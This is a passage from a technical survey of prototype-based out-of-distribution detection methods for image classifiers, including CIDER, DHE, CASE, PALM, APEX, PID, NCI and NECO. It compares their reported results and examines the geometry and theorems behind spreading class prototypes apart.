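The square is zero when a pair has cosine $-1/(K-1)$, so the loss reaches its minimum at the equal spacing described above. Unlike CIDER's dispersion loss, it penalises pairs that are farther apart than this as well as pairs that are closer. Step 4 uses CIDER's compactness loss with the same temperature of 0.1. Training uses no dispersion loss because the prototypes no longer move.

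Starting from class averages makes less difference than it might seem, because the final prototypes are all the same angle apart. The cat prototype is as far from dog as from truck, and rotating or reflecting the sphere can turn any assignment of classes to positions into any other. The final prototypes therefore contain no information about which classes looked alike in step 1. The encoder has to learn features that separate cats from dogs by the same angle as cats from trucks, and the procedure doesn't determine where those features place an input from an unseen class, such as a fox.

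With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, DHE reached an average FPR95 of 43.52%, lower than CIDER's in the same comparison. Zou and colleagues also prove theorems that link wider angles between prototypes to fewer false positives. The five OOD datasets are the same far-OOD ones Ming and colleagues used, and the main paper has no near-OOD test.

Zou and colleagues also report that an epoch takes 50 seconds with DHE, 131 with CIDER, and 50 with SupCon. They attribute the difference to CIDER's moving average. Lu and colleagues measured a much smaller gap on their own hardware, with 24 seconds for CIDER and 19 for SupCon. Their method, PALM, took 20 seconds even though it updates six moving-average prototypes per class, so a moving average need not add much time. CIDER's pseudocode updates the prototypes once per image copy, which may explain much of its extra time.

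### Prototypes learned by gradient descent

Prototypes can also be ordinary trainable weights, which gradient descent adjusts along with the rest of the network:

$$\boldsymbol\mu_c \leftarrow \text{Normalize}\!\left(\boldsymbol\mu_c - \eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\boldsymbol\mu_c}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Ming and colleagues compared this with the moving average on CIFAR-10, keeping the other settings the same. Over three runs, the moving average had an FPR95 of 12.57%, which was 5.08 points lower than with learned prototypes. The AUROC gap was much smaller, 97.56% against 96.84%. The moving average also varied less between runs, and Ming and colleagues say that learned prototypes can be more sensitive to how they start out.

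The comparison changes which parameters the dispersion loss trains, as well as the update rule. When the prototypes are trainable weights, the dispersion loss moves them directly and sends no gradient to the encoder, so they can spread out while the embeddings lag behind, pulled after them only by the compactness loss. With a moving average, the prototypes can spread only if the embeddings do. This difference could explain part of the 5-point gap. Tuning may explain another part, because Ming and colleagues chose the update factor for the moving average but did not tune the learning rate separately for the learned prototypes.

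In *CASE*, Feng, Jin and Wang (2024) instead learn the prototypes, which they call class centres, by gradient descent. They argue that fixed prototypes restrict the network because they can't reflect which classes look alike, and that prototypes estimated from a batch are inaccurate when the batch contains few images of a class.

CASE uses Euclidean distance, but it is still a method on the sphere. Feng and colleagues scale both the embedding $\mathbf{z}$ and the centres $\mathbf{w}_j$ to length one before measuring the squared distance, which then equals $2-2\cos\theta$. Their compactness loss for an image of class $y$ is

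$$-\log\frac{\exp(-\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{w}_y\rVert^2/s)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert^2/s)} = -\log\frac{\exp(2\,\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{w}_y/s)}{\sum_j\exp(2\,\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{w}_j/s)}.$$

The constant 2 in the distance cancels, which leaves CIDER's compactness loss with temperature $s/2$. Unlike in CIDER, a small extra layer computes $s$, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each image.

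The separability loss serves the same purpose as CIDER's dispersion loss. It averages $\exp(-\lVert\mathbf{w}_j-\mathbf{w}_k\rVert^2)$ over all pairs of centres. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, and minimising it as printed would pull the centres together.) On the sphere this is proportional to $\exp(2\cos\theta)$, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, compared with 0.1 in CIDER, so the loss focuses much less on close pairs. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, dog would account for 25% of the push on the cat prototype, compared with 95% in CIDER.

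Feng and colleagues compared CASE with CESED, an earlier method by Feng and others that fixes evenly spaced centres in advance. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the average FPR95 was 47.34% for CASE and 52.47% for CESED. They credit the gap to learning the centres, but the two methods also use different training losses. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper reports 59.67% for CESED in another table, with the same detection score and number of test datasets. On CIFAR-10, CASE beat CESED by about 5 points, but its 20.18% was worse than the 17.10% of G-ODIN, a 2020 method without a separability loss.

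CASE's own ablation casts further doubt on the idea that its advantage over CESED comes from learning the centres. Without the separability loss, the learned centres gave an FPR95 of 52.58%, almost identical to the lower CESED figure. If CESED's centres are as evenly spaced as Feng and colleagues say, CASE's can't have a wider average angle, so greater dispersion can't explain why CASE did better.

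The two tests of learned prototypes differ in almost every respect.

| | Test in CIDER | Test in CASE |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to learned prototypes | Moving average | Fixed and evenly spaced |
| Known classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Training loss | Same for both | Different |
| Detection score | Distance to training embeddings | Softmax confidence, adjusted with a temperature and a small change to the image |
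| OOD datasets | Five, all far-OOD | Nine, including the other CIFAR dataset |
| FPR95 with learned prototypes | 5.08 points worse | 5.13 points better on CIFAR-100 |

Ming and colleagues did not test fixed prototypes and Feng and colleagues did not test a moving average, so their results are compatible. Together, they would rank the moving average first, learned prototypes second and fixed ones last. But Zou and colleagues found fixed prototypes better than CIDER's moving average, so the three results give no consistent ranking. Each group found that the kind of prototype it had chosen worked best. Ming and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled, since it keeps the losses and settings the same, but it covers only CIFAR-10 and far-OOD inputs.

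One of CASE's nine datasets is near-OOD (CIFAR-10 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, and vice versa). The main paper reports only averages over all nine, which don't show whether learning the centres helps with near-OOD inputs.

### PALM

All of these methods use one prototype per class. A class of dogs might contain poodles and greyhounds, and a single prototype has to lie somewhere between them. Lu and colleagues found that some CIFAR-100 images lie almost 90° from their class's prototype in CIDER (a cosine of nearly zero). PALM gives each class $K$ prototypes, six by default, so that each can represent a group of similar images. If this makes the groups tighter, the gaps between classes can grow even if the classes don't move.

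PALM models class $c$ as a mixture of vMF distributions with prototypes $\mathbf{p}^c_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}^c_K$:

$$p(\mathbf{z}\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w^c_k\,Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mathbf{p}_k^{c\top}\mathbf{z}).$$

The weight $w^c_k$ says how strongly the embedding belongs to prototype $k$. PALM computes the weights afresh for each batch. If the columns of $\mathbf{P}^c$ are the prototypes of class $c$ and the columns of $\mathbf{Z}^c$ are its embeddings in the batch, then the matrix of weights is

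$$\mathbf{W}^c=\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{u})\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{P}^{c\top}\mathbf{Z}^c}{\epsilon}\right)\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{v}).$$

The exponential gives closer prototypes more weight. With Lu and colleagues' setting of $\epsilon=0.05$, a prototype at cosine 0.9 gets 7.4 times the weight of one at cosine 0.8, before rescaling. The vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ then rescale the rows and columns so that total weight is equal across prototypes and equal across images. Three rounds of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which rescales rows and columns in turn, give a good approximation. Finally, PALM keeps the five largest weights for each image and sets the sixth to zero.

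The equal shares keep the images from all collecting around one prototype, but they are a strong constraint on small batches. In a batch the size of CIDER's, each CIFAR-100 class has about ten image copies for six prototypes. If all ten show poodles, the rescaling still spreads their weight evenly over the six prototypes.

The weights enter the likelihood loss, which replaces CIDER's compactness loss. For an image of class $y$ with embedding $\mathbf{z}$, it is

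$$-\log\frac{A_y}{A_1+\dots+A_C}, \qquad A_c=\sum_{k} w^c_k\,\exp(\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{p}^c_k/\tau),$$

averaged over the batch. Here $A_c$ measures how similar the embedding is to the prototypes of class $c$, with the weights deciding how much each prototype counts.

The numerator pulls an image mainly towards the nearby prototypes of its class, so in a class of dogs, a poodle need not move towards the greyhounds. With $K=1$, the loss reduces to the compactness loss. The weights also determine how much each embedding contributes to the moving average of each prototype.

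A prototype contrastive loss acts on the prototypes alone. For prototype $k$ of class $c$ it is, in essence,

$$-\log\sum_{k'\neq k}\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{p}_k^{c\top}\mathbf{p}_{k'}^{c}}{\tau_p}\right)+\log\sum_{c'\neq c}\sum_{k''}\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{p}_k^{c\top}\mathbf{p}_{k''}^{c'}}{\tau_p}\right).$$

The first part of PALM's prototype loss attracts prototypes of the same class to one another. Without that attraction, the six dog prototypes could drift to different parts of the sphere, but if it were too strong, they would merge and leave PALM with one prototype per class. The second part extends CIDER's dispersion loss to several prototypes per class.

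On CIFAR-100, PALM had an average FPR95 of 28.02% on the five far-OOD datasets, compared with 40.85% for Lu and colleagues' run of CIDER. Over three runs, PALM averaged 31.34%, with a standard deviation of 3.88 points. On CIFAR-10, PALM did worse than CIDER, with 14.96% against 13.01%. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, PALM's 33.17% was better than CIDER's 37.47% but worse than the 32.35% of SSD+, which uses no prototypes in training.

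Lu and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class on CIFAR-100. They report that detection was worse with one prototype and improved as the number grew, but they show this only in a chart. PALM also differs from CIDER in its slower moving average, its Mahalanobis score and the attraction between prototypes. The score explains little of the gap, since PALM still reached 30.23% with the KNN score. Even without the prototype contrastive loss, PALM reached 33.77%, about 7 points better than CIDER.

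They also present PALM's clusters as more compact, measured by the cosine between an image and its nearest prototype. This comparison favours PALM by construction, because with 600 prototypes instead of 100, the nearest one will tend to be closer even if the embeddings do not change.

### Choosing the number of prototypes for each class

Using a fixed number of prototypes per class doesn't account for some classes being more varied than others. Two methods from 2026, both with Ningkang Peng as first author, let the number differ between classes.

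*Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts from a fault in PALM. In a retrained PALM network, 55 of the 600 prototypes lay within about 8° of a prototype from another class, and some almost coincided. These close pairs mostly involved classes that look alike, such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train.

PALM's contrastive loss should push such prototypes apart, but its temperature of $\tau_p = 0.5$ makes the push weak. Suppose a leopard prototype coincides with a tiger prototype and is orthogonal to the other 593 prototypes outside its class. The tiger prototype contributes $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ to the second sum above and the others contribute 1 each, so the tiger prototype gets about 1% of the weight. At CIDER's temperature of 0.1, it would get 97%.

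The remedy, called an adaptive prototype manifold (APM), is to choose the number of prototypes for each class once, before training. DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network, turns the training images into features. For each candidate number $k$, the method fits a mixture of $k$ Gaussian clusters to the features of class $c$, and it picks the number that minimises the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

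$$K_c^* = \arg\min_k\big[N(k,D)\ln n_c - 2\ln\hat{L}_c(k)\big].$$

Here $\hat{L}_c(k)$ is the likelihood of the best fit, $N(k,D)$ is the number of parameters in a mixture of $k$ clusters in $D$ dimensions, and $n_c$ is the number of images. More clusters always fit better, but each extra parameter adds $\ln n_c$ to the penalty, about 6.2 for the 500 training images in a CIFAR-100 class. Training is then much the same as in PALM.

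The main ablation compares several ways of choosing the numbers, again by average FPR95 on the five far-OOD datasets.

| Prototypes per class | FPR95 | Colliding prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Six for every class (PALM) | 33.41% | 55 |
| Random numbers | 32.74% | 25 |
| BIC numbers, shuffled between classes | 30.81% | 18 |
| BIC numbers, each for its own class | 30.10% | 0 |

The paper treats the correct match between class and number as central to the method. But the last two rows differ by only 0.7 points, and the standard deviation for APM is 1.29. Removing the last 18 collisions barely changed far-OOD detection. This counts somewhat against the idea that close prototypes limit far-OOD detection, although collisions between leopard and tiger could matter more for near-OOD inputs, such as other big cats. The paper's PALM baseline is also weak. Lu and colleagues' own three-run average for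 PALM, 31.34%, is within about one standard deviation of APM's result.

The full method, APEX, adds a new detection score. It rates each prototype by how close its images are and how far away the nearest prototype of another class is, and combines these ratings into a confidence $\text{Conf}(c)$ for each class. The score is then

$$\min_c \frac{(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu_c)}{1+\alpha\,\text{Conf}(c)},$$

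where $\mathbf{h}$ is the encoder's feature vector, $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ the mean feature vector of class $c$, $\Sigma$ the pooled covariance and $\alpha$ a constant, set to 0.5. This is the Mahalanobis distance, shortened for classes with good prototypes, so those classes accept inputs from farther away. It reduced FPR95 from 30.10% to 29.32%, which is again less than the variation between runs. The same score helped CIDER more, lowering its FPR95 from 46.97% to 43.36%.

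### Prototype birth and death

*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PID, a method that changes the number of prototypes during training. PID keeps PALM's losses and adds two rules.

The birth rule splits prototypes whose images are too spread out. For prototype $k$ of class $c$, let $v_k^c$ be the average squared distance of its images from their mean. If $v_k^c$ stays above twice the average for the class, PID replaces the prototype with two, placed along the direction in which the images vary most.

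The death rule removes prototypes near the boundary between classes. It uses the ratio

$$B_k^c=\frac{\min_{j\neq c,\,k'}\,(1-\mathbf{p}_k^{c\top}\mathbf{p}_{k'}^{j})}{\min_{k'\neq k}\,(1-\mathbf{p}_k^{c\top}\mathbf{p}_{k'}^{c})},$$

the distance to the nearest prototype of another class divided by the distance to the nearest one of the same class. PID removes a prototype when the ratio is too low, with a threshold of 2.5. Suppose a dog prototype has cosine 0.8 with another dog prototype and 0.6 with a cat prototype. The ratio is $0.4/0.2 = 2$, so it goes. At cosine 0.4 with the cat, the ratio would be 3 and it would stay. The rule thus increases the separation between classes by deleting prototypes instead of moving them. It can also delete a prototype that lies far from the others in its class, and such a prototype may stand for the unusual images that motivated using several in the first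 place.

The method adds prototypes from epoch 200 to 250 and removes them from epoch 250 to 300, out of 500. On CIFAR-100 the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of fewer than two per class. If every class kept at least one, at least 32 classes had exactly one. This fits poorly with Lu and colleagues' finding that more prototypes work better, unless the temporary increase is what helps.

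Peng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 25.27% for PID on the five far-OOD datasets, compared with 33.41% for PALM. The gain is smaller against the 28.02% that Lu and colleagues report for PALM with its default settings, and the AUROCs are almost the same, at 93.93% for PID and 93.82% for PALM. In an ablation, Peng and colleagues remove the two rules in turn.

| Version of PID | FPR95 |
|---|---|
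| Births and deaths | 25.27% |
| Births only | 34.42% |
| Deaths only | 41.20% |
| Neither | 43.04% |

The bottom row is puzzling because PID without births or deaths should be close to PALM, yet it is nearly 10 points worse than PALM in the same paper. Some of the apparent benefit of the birth and death rules may therefore come from a weak baseline.

PID is also very sensitive to the birth threshold. Increasing the factor from 2.0 to 2.1 raised FPR95 from 25.27% to 38.56%, and lowering the factor to 1.9 raised it to 36.70%. At all five other values Peng and colleagues tried, PID did worse than their PALM baseline, sometimes only slightly. They acknowledge that the factor needs precise tuning. The sensitivity test uses the same average as the main result, so choosing the best factor from it amounts to tuning on the test data. A practitioner who does not know the OOD inputs in advance could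 not do that.

### Near-OOD results with several prototypes

PALM, APEX and PID, the three methods with several prototypes per class, were all tested on near-OOD inputs with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The inputs came from CIFAR-10, LSUN-FIX, ImageNet-FIX and ImageNet-RESIZE. Average FPR95 was 77.88% for CIDER, 64.40% for PALM in Lu and colleagues' runs, 63.33% for APEX and 63.59% for PID. APEX and PID, both from 2026, improve on PALM's FPR95 by about one point, but their average AUROC is lower than Lu and colleagues report for PALM.

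Most of the improvement over CIDER comes from ImageNet-RESIZE, where FPR95 was 56.89% for CIDER, 27.02% for PALM and 19.28% for PID. Tack and colleagues introduced the FIX datasets in 2020 because the older resized images contained processing artefacts that made them easy to detect. Methods may therefore succeed on ImageNet-RESIZE more by detecting those artefacts than by recognising unfamiliar objects. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet-FIX, where FPR95 was 78.83% for CIDER, 66.19% for PALM and 68.89% for PID.

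CIFAR-10 is the hardest of the four for the newest methods. The table compares AUROC on CIFAR-10 with average AUROC on the five far-OOD datasets. The PID figures come from Peng and colleagues, and the others from Lu and colleagues.

| Method | Far-OOD | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75.27% | 76.30% |
| SSD+ | 85.91% | 73.70% |
| KNN+ | 86.14% | 75.91% |
| CIDER | 89.34% | 73.30% |
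| PALM | 93.82% | 72.28% |
| PID | 93.93% | 67.71% |

From the KNN+ row down, each method does better than the one above it on far-OOD inputs and worse on CIFAR-10. The differences between neighbouring rows are often small, and most of the figures have no measure of variation between runs. But PID's CIFAR-10 score is 26 points below its far-OOD average and almost 9 points below the score for plain softmax confidence. One possible reason is that tighter clusters keep less of the detail that distinguishes a CIFAR-10 truck from the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, so the network maps both to the same place.

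## What geometry proves about prototype angles and false positives

Zou and colleagues support DHE with two theorems. Theorem 3 links wider spacing between prototypes to fewer false positives, and Theorem 4 gives the largest possible spacing. This limit applies to every method in the previous sections and takes only a few lines of algebra to derive.

### The limit on spacing

Take $K$ prototypes $\boldsymbol\mu_1,\dots,\boldsymbol\mu_K$ of length one. The squared distance between two of them is $2-2\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j$. Over all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, the squared distances add up to

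$$\sum_{i<j}\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_i-\boldsymbol\mu_j\rVert^2 = K(K-1)-2\sum_{i<j}\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j.$$

The squared length of the prototypes' sum contains the same cosines:

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i\boldsymbol\mu_i\Big\rVert^2 = K+2\sum_{i<j}\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j.$$

Adding the two equations cancels the cosines and leaves

$$\sum_{i<j}\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_i-\boldsymbol\mu_j\rVert^2 = K^2-\Big\lVert\sum_i\boldsymbol\mu_i\Big\rVert^2.$$

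The squared length of the sum of $K$ unit-length prototypes can't be negative, so the squared distances between pairs add up to at most $K^2$, and the average cosine over all pairs is at least $-1/(K-1)$. The closest pair has a cosine at least as large as the average, so its angle is at most $\arccos(-1/(K-1))$. This limit is 96.4° for ten classes, 90.6° for 100 and 90.06° for 1,000. With many classes, prototypes at right angles are almost as far apart as they can be.

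In a simplex arrangement, every pair has exactly this cosine. Three prototypes form an equilateral triangle in a plane, 120° apart, and four form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, 109.5° apart. In general, a simplex of $K$ prototypes needs $K-1$ dimensions. To see why, write all the cosines in a $K\times K$ matrix:

$$\mathbf{G}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(\mathbf{I}-\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

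This matrix sends the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$ to zero and multiplies every vector perpendicular to it by $K/(K-1)$, so its rank is $K-1$. The rank of a matrix of dot products equals the number of dimensions the vectors span, so these vectors need a space of at least $K-1$ dimensions. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of the simplex.

A simplex in CIDER's 128-dimensional output can have at most 129 classes, too few for ImageNet's thousand. Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *MahaVar* that the vision transformer ViT-B also has too few dimensions for ImageNet, with 768 features where a simplex needs 999. But 1,000 prototypes can be spaced almost as widely in 768 dimensions. Each axis offers two opposite directions, 1,536 in all, and any two of these are at least 90° apart. The smallest angle is only 0.06° less than in a simplex, although the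 angles are no longer all equal.

### Why the average angle is not enough

The squared distances between prototypes add up to at most $K^2$, as in Theorem 4, and a simplex, where every pair of prototypes has cosine $-1/(K-1)$, reaches this limit. The theorem's claim that no other layout reaches it is false for four or more classes, because the prototypes only have to sum to zero. For example, four prototypes at the corners of a square in the plane have squared distances of 2 for each of the four sides and 4 for each of the two diagonals. These add up to 16, or $4^2$, the same total as for a tetrahedron.

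With ten classes, the prototypes could even sit in two groups of five at opposite poles of the sphere.

| Layout of ten prototypes | Average cosine | Average angle | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | −0.111 | 96.4° | 96.4° |
| Evenly spaced around a circle | −0.111 | 100° | 36° |
| Five at each pole | −0.111 | 100° | 0° |

In the polar layout, each class prototype coincides with four others, yet the average cosine between prototypes is as low as possible. The average angle is even larger than in the simplex.

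Zou and colleagues show that the squared distances between prototypes add up to $K^2$ when the prototypes sum to zero, but they give no argument for their further claim that all the pairwise distances must be equal. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a contrastive loss, deriving the zero sum and the equal angles separately. The equal angles there follow from the exponentials in the loss, which a plain sum of squared distances doesn't have.

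The mistake doesn't change DHE's training target, because its angular spread loss is lowest at the simplex. The loss is 0 there and would be about 11.5 in the polar layout. Gradient descent may not always find that minimum. The loss is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and the cosines inside it are products of the coordinates that gradient descent adjusts, so Zou and colleagues' comparison to minimising a quadratic function doesn't show that it will. Their pseudocode repeats until the loss is exactly zero, which is impossible when the space has too few dimensions for a simplex. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the explicit construction in the previous section produces the simplex directly.

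Measuring dispersion only by the average angle can miss two classes that share a prototype. A hundred classes form 4,950 pairs. If leopard and tiger share one prototype and every other pair is at 90°, the average cosine still corresponds to an angle of 89.99°. Papers should report the smallest pairwise angle as well as the average. The smallest angle reaches its upper limit only when the prototypes form a simplex, because the largest cosine can equal the average only if all the cosines are equal.

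### Losses with the same ideal layout

CIDER's dispersion loss has the same minimum as DHE's. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{average cosine}}{\tau} \;\geq\; -\frac{1}{\tau(K-1)}.$$

The loss reaches the bound only if the cosines are all equal and the prototypes sum to zero, which means the prototypes form a simplex. With ten classes and $\tau=0.1$, the loss is −1.1 for the simplex and 9.2 for the polar layout. Zou and colleagues argue that CIDER can't guarantee maximal dispersion because training may get stuck in a local optimum. The two methods have the same ideal prototypes, so this argument is about optimisation. Zou and colleagues report no angles for CIDER's prototypes to support it.

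The same arrangement is optimal for SupCon, even though SupCon has no dispersion term. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026) proves that the SupCon loss has a unique minimum, up to rotations and reflections. At that minimum, every embedding coincides with its class prototype, and the prototypes form a simplex if all classes have the same number of samples. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for ordinary cross-entropy when the features and weights have limited length.

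A dispersion term therefore can't improve a SupCon network's ideal layout on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, where the classes are equally large. It can only help training get closer to that layout. Real networks can fall short of it because they have to compute embeddings from images and train for a limited time, whereas the proofs treat embeddings as points that can go anywhere. The measured angles in the next section show how close networks get with and without the term.

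### DHE's theorem about false positives

According to Theorem 3, the false positive rate (FPR) of a distance-based detector satisfies

$$\text{FPR} \propto \frac{r_{\text{within}}}{r_{\text{between}}},$$

where $r_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between an embedding and its class prototype, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between prototypes. Doubling the distance between prototypes would halve the false positives if the clusters stayed equally tight. The proof goes as follows.

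1. Set the threshold $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ standard deviations below the average ID score. Whatever the distribution of scores, the detector then rejects at most a share $\alpha$ of ID inputs.
2. Treat the region that the detector accepts as $K$ separate balls, one around each class, with a radius $\rho$ that depends on the threshold.
3. Assume that OOD embeddings occupy a ball of radius $C_o\,r_{\text{between}}$, where $C_o$ is an unknown constant.
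4. Divide the accepted volume by the total volume and multiply by a density factor $\pi$. In $D$ dimensions, this gives

$$\text{FPR}=\pi K\left(\frac{\rho}{C_o\,r_{\text{between}}}\right)^{D}.$$

5. Replace $\rho$ with $r_{\text{within}}$, because the two rise and fall together, and drop the exponent $D$.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the OOD ball, the space for OOD inputs, grows as the prototypes move apart, so that the known classes fill a smaller share of it. But DHE puts all embeddings on a unit sphere, whose size is fixed. Suppose that cat and dog prototypes lie on a circle and the detector accepts anything within 35° of either. With the prototypes 60° apart, the two accepted arcs overlap and cover 130° of the circle, or 36%. At 90° apart, they no longer overlap and cover 140°, or 39%. If OOD inputs were equally likely to land anywhere on the circle, spreading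 the prototypes would slightly increase false positives until the overlap ended at 70°, and would make no difference beyond that.

Encoders don't spread real OOD inputs evenly over the hypersphere. In 128 dimensions, a random direction has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of lying within 60° of any of a hundred prototypes. Detectors trained on CIFAR-100 accept around 40% of far-OOD inputs, so the encoder must place many of those inputs much closer to the known classes than random directions would be.

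The proof represents where the encoder puts OOD inputs only through the density factor $\pi$. This factor is large if foxes land in the dog cluster and small if they land far from every class. It also depends on the encoder's weights, which change when training spreads the prototypes. Zou and colleagues treat it as a constant, so the theorem doesn't constrain where OOD inputs land. The main assumption of the argument for dispersion, that unfamiliar inputs fall in the gaps between classes, is therefore unproven.

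The other steps are loose too. If the exponent stayed at $D=128$, moving prototypes from 60° to 90° apart would divide the FPR by $2^{64}$, so the formula does not imply proportionality. For $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold lies about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, the detector would reject only about four in a million ID inputs, instead of the 5% that FPR95 allows.

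Zou and colleagues also test the theorem by training networks on CIFAR-100 with prototypes at four angles. The table compares the networks' average FPR95 on five far-OOD datasets with the values that strict proportionality would predict from the 30° result if the clusters stayed equally tight.

| Angle between prototypes | Distance between prototypes | Predicted FPR95 | Measured FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
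| 30° | 0.52 | (55.2%) | 55.2% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 28.6% | 48.7% |
| 90° | 1.41 | 20.2% | 45.3% |
| 90.6° (maximum) | 1.42 | 20.1% | 43.5% |

FPR95 falls as the angle grows, but much more slowly than the theorem predicts. Looser clusters at wide angles could explain part of the difference, but Zou and colleagues don't report within-class distances for these networks. The last step, from 90° to the maximum, lowers FPR95 by 1.8 points, which is less than the 3.7-point standard deviation of DHE's result over three training runs.

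Almost 80% of the drop in average FPR95 also comes from one dataset, the scene photographs of LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 54.4% to 15.6% as the angle between prototypes increased from 30° to 90°. On iSUN, another set of scenes, 60° worked best. On Places365, AUROC peaked at 73.1% with prototypes 60° apart and was lowest, at 69.0%, with the maximum spacing. Zou and colleagues attribute the poor results on Places365 to features that its images share with CIFAR-100. If they are right, wider spacing helped least where the unfamiliar inputs most resembled the known classes.

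### How much an input in the gap gains

Although Theorem 3 doesn't hold up, there is an exact result for inputs that do lie between classes. Suppose an embedding is equally close to $m$ prototypes and every pair of those prototypes has cosine $c$. The smallest possible angle $\theta$ between the embedding and each of them satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)c}{m}}.$$

The embedding reaches this angle when it points along the prototypes' average. If it also has features that no prototype has, it lies farther from the prototypes.

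| Prototypes equally close to the input | Prototypes 60° apart | Prototypes 90° apart | Simplex of ten (96.4°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30° | 45° | 48.2° |
| 3 | 35.3° | 54.7° | 59.4° |
| 4 | 37.8° | 60° | 65.9° |
| 10 | 42.1° | 71.6° | 90° |

When the angle between prototypes widens from 60° to 90°, an input that resembles ten classes equally ends up almost 30° farther from their prototypes, about twice the increase for a fox midway between cat and dog. The increase is larger the more known classes an input resembles at once, which may be one reason why wide spacing helps more with detecting textures and scenes than unfamiliar animals. With a hundred classes, going from right angles to a full simplex increases the fox's angle to the cat and dog prototypes from 45° to only 45.3°, too little to make a practical difference.

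Spreading the prototypes tends to help least with near-OOD inputs that resemble one particular class. Suppose the fox lies a third of the way from dog to cat and stays a third of the way as the angle between the prototypes grows from 60° to 90°. Its angle from the dog prototype grows from 20° to 30°, so a 35° threshold still accepts it as in-distribution. A fox exactly at the dog prototype stays at 0° however far the prototypes spread.

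### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers also move towards a simplex if training continues after they classify every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 as neural collapse, which has four parts.

- The features of each class shrink onto their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean of all features, become equally long and form a simplex.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean, again measured from the overall mean.
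- The classifier's decision becomes the same as picking the nearest class mean.

In a standard ResNet, the encoder features are averages of non-negative activations, so no two feature vectors can be more than 90° apart. A simplex can appear only when angles are measured from the overall mean of the features. CIDER and KNN+ score inputs on these features without subtracting the mean, so the angles in the score stay at or below 90° even if the prototypes on the training sphere are 96.4° apart.

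Neural collapse describes the features of training images. Several groups have used it to predict what happens to OOD inputs, which requires further assumptions.

### NCI and NECO

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, combine the first and third parts of neural collapse to show that, once the overall mean is subtracted, the features of training images converge to the weight vector of their predicted class, up to a scale factor. For networks that have only partly collapsed, they hypothesize that ID features align more closely with the weight vector than OOD features do. They also hypothesize that ID features lie farther from the origin, because they must spread out to form a simplex. Training does not use OOD inputs, so it would not push their features into either position.

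Their detector, NCI, scores an input with feature vector $\mathbf{h}$ and predicted class $c$ as

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_c,\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu_G)\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_c\rVert_2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert_1,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the weight vector, $\boldsymbol\mu_G$ is the overall mean and $\alpha$ sets the importance of length. On a CIFAR-10 network, the score already reached an AUROC of 94.4% for SVHN after 50 epochs, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence.

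House numbers are a favourable test because they share little with the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. The hypothesis about direction is weaker for near-OOD inputs, because features learned from dogs can also move a fox image's feature vector towards the dog direction. Müller and Hein's results on ImageNet models suggested that the hypothesis about length also has limited support. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, a filter on feature length raised NCI's average AUROC on ImageNet from 84.5% to 88.2% for a ResNet-50, but by no more than 0.2 points for two transformers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their validation procedure set the weight on length to zero.

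Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose a fifth part of neural collapse. As training goes on, the mean of the OOD features becomes orthogonal to the mean of every known class. They observed this trend in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. Their score measures how much of an input's feature vector lies in the space that the known classes occupy:

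$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{P}$ projects onto the main directions of variation in the ID features. The score is near 1 for an input made up entirely of known-class features and 0 for one that has none.

Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that the score is zero for the OOD mean if the network has fully collapsed and their fifth property holds. As they point out, individual OOD inputs can still have nonzero scores. In a transformer, whose features can be negative, half the foxes could lie 10° from the cat mean and the other half 170° from it, and the average fox would still be orthogonal to the cat mean. The detector would mistake the foxes at 10° for cats.

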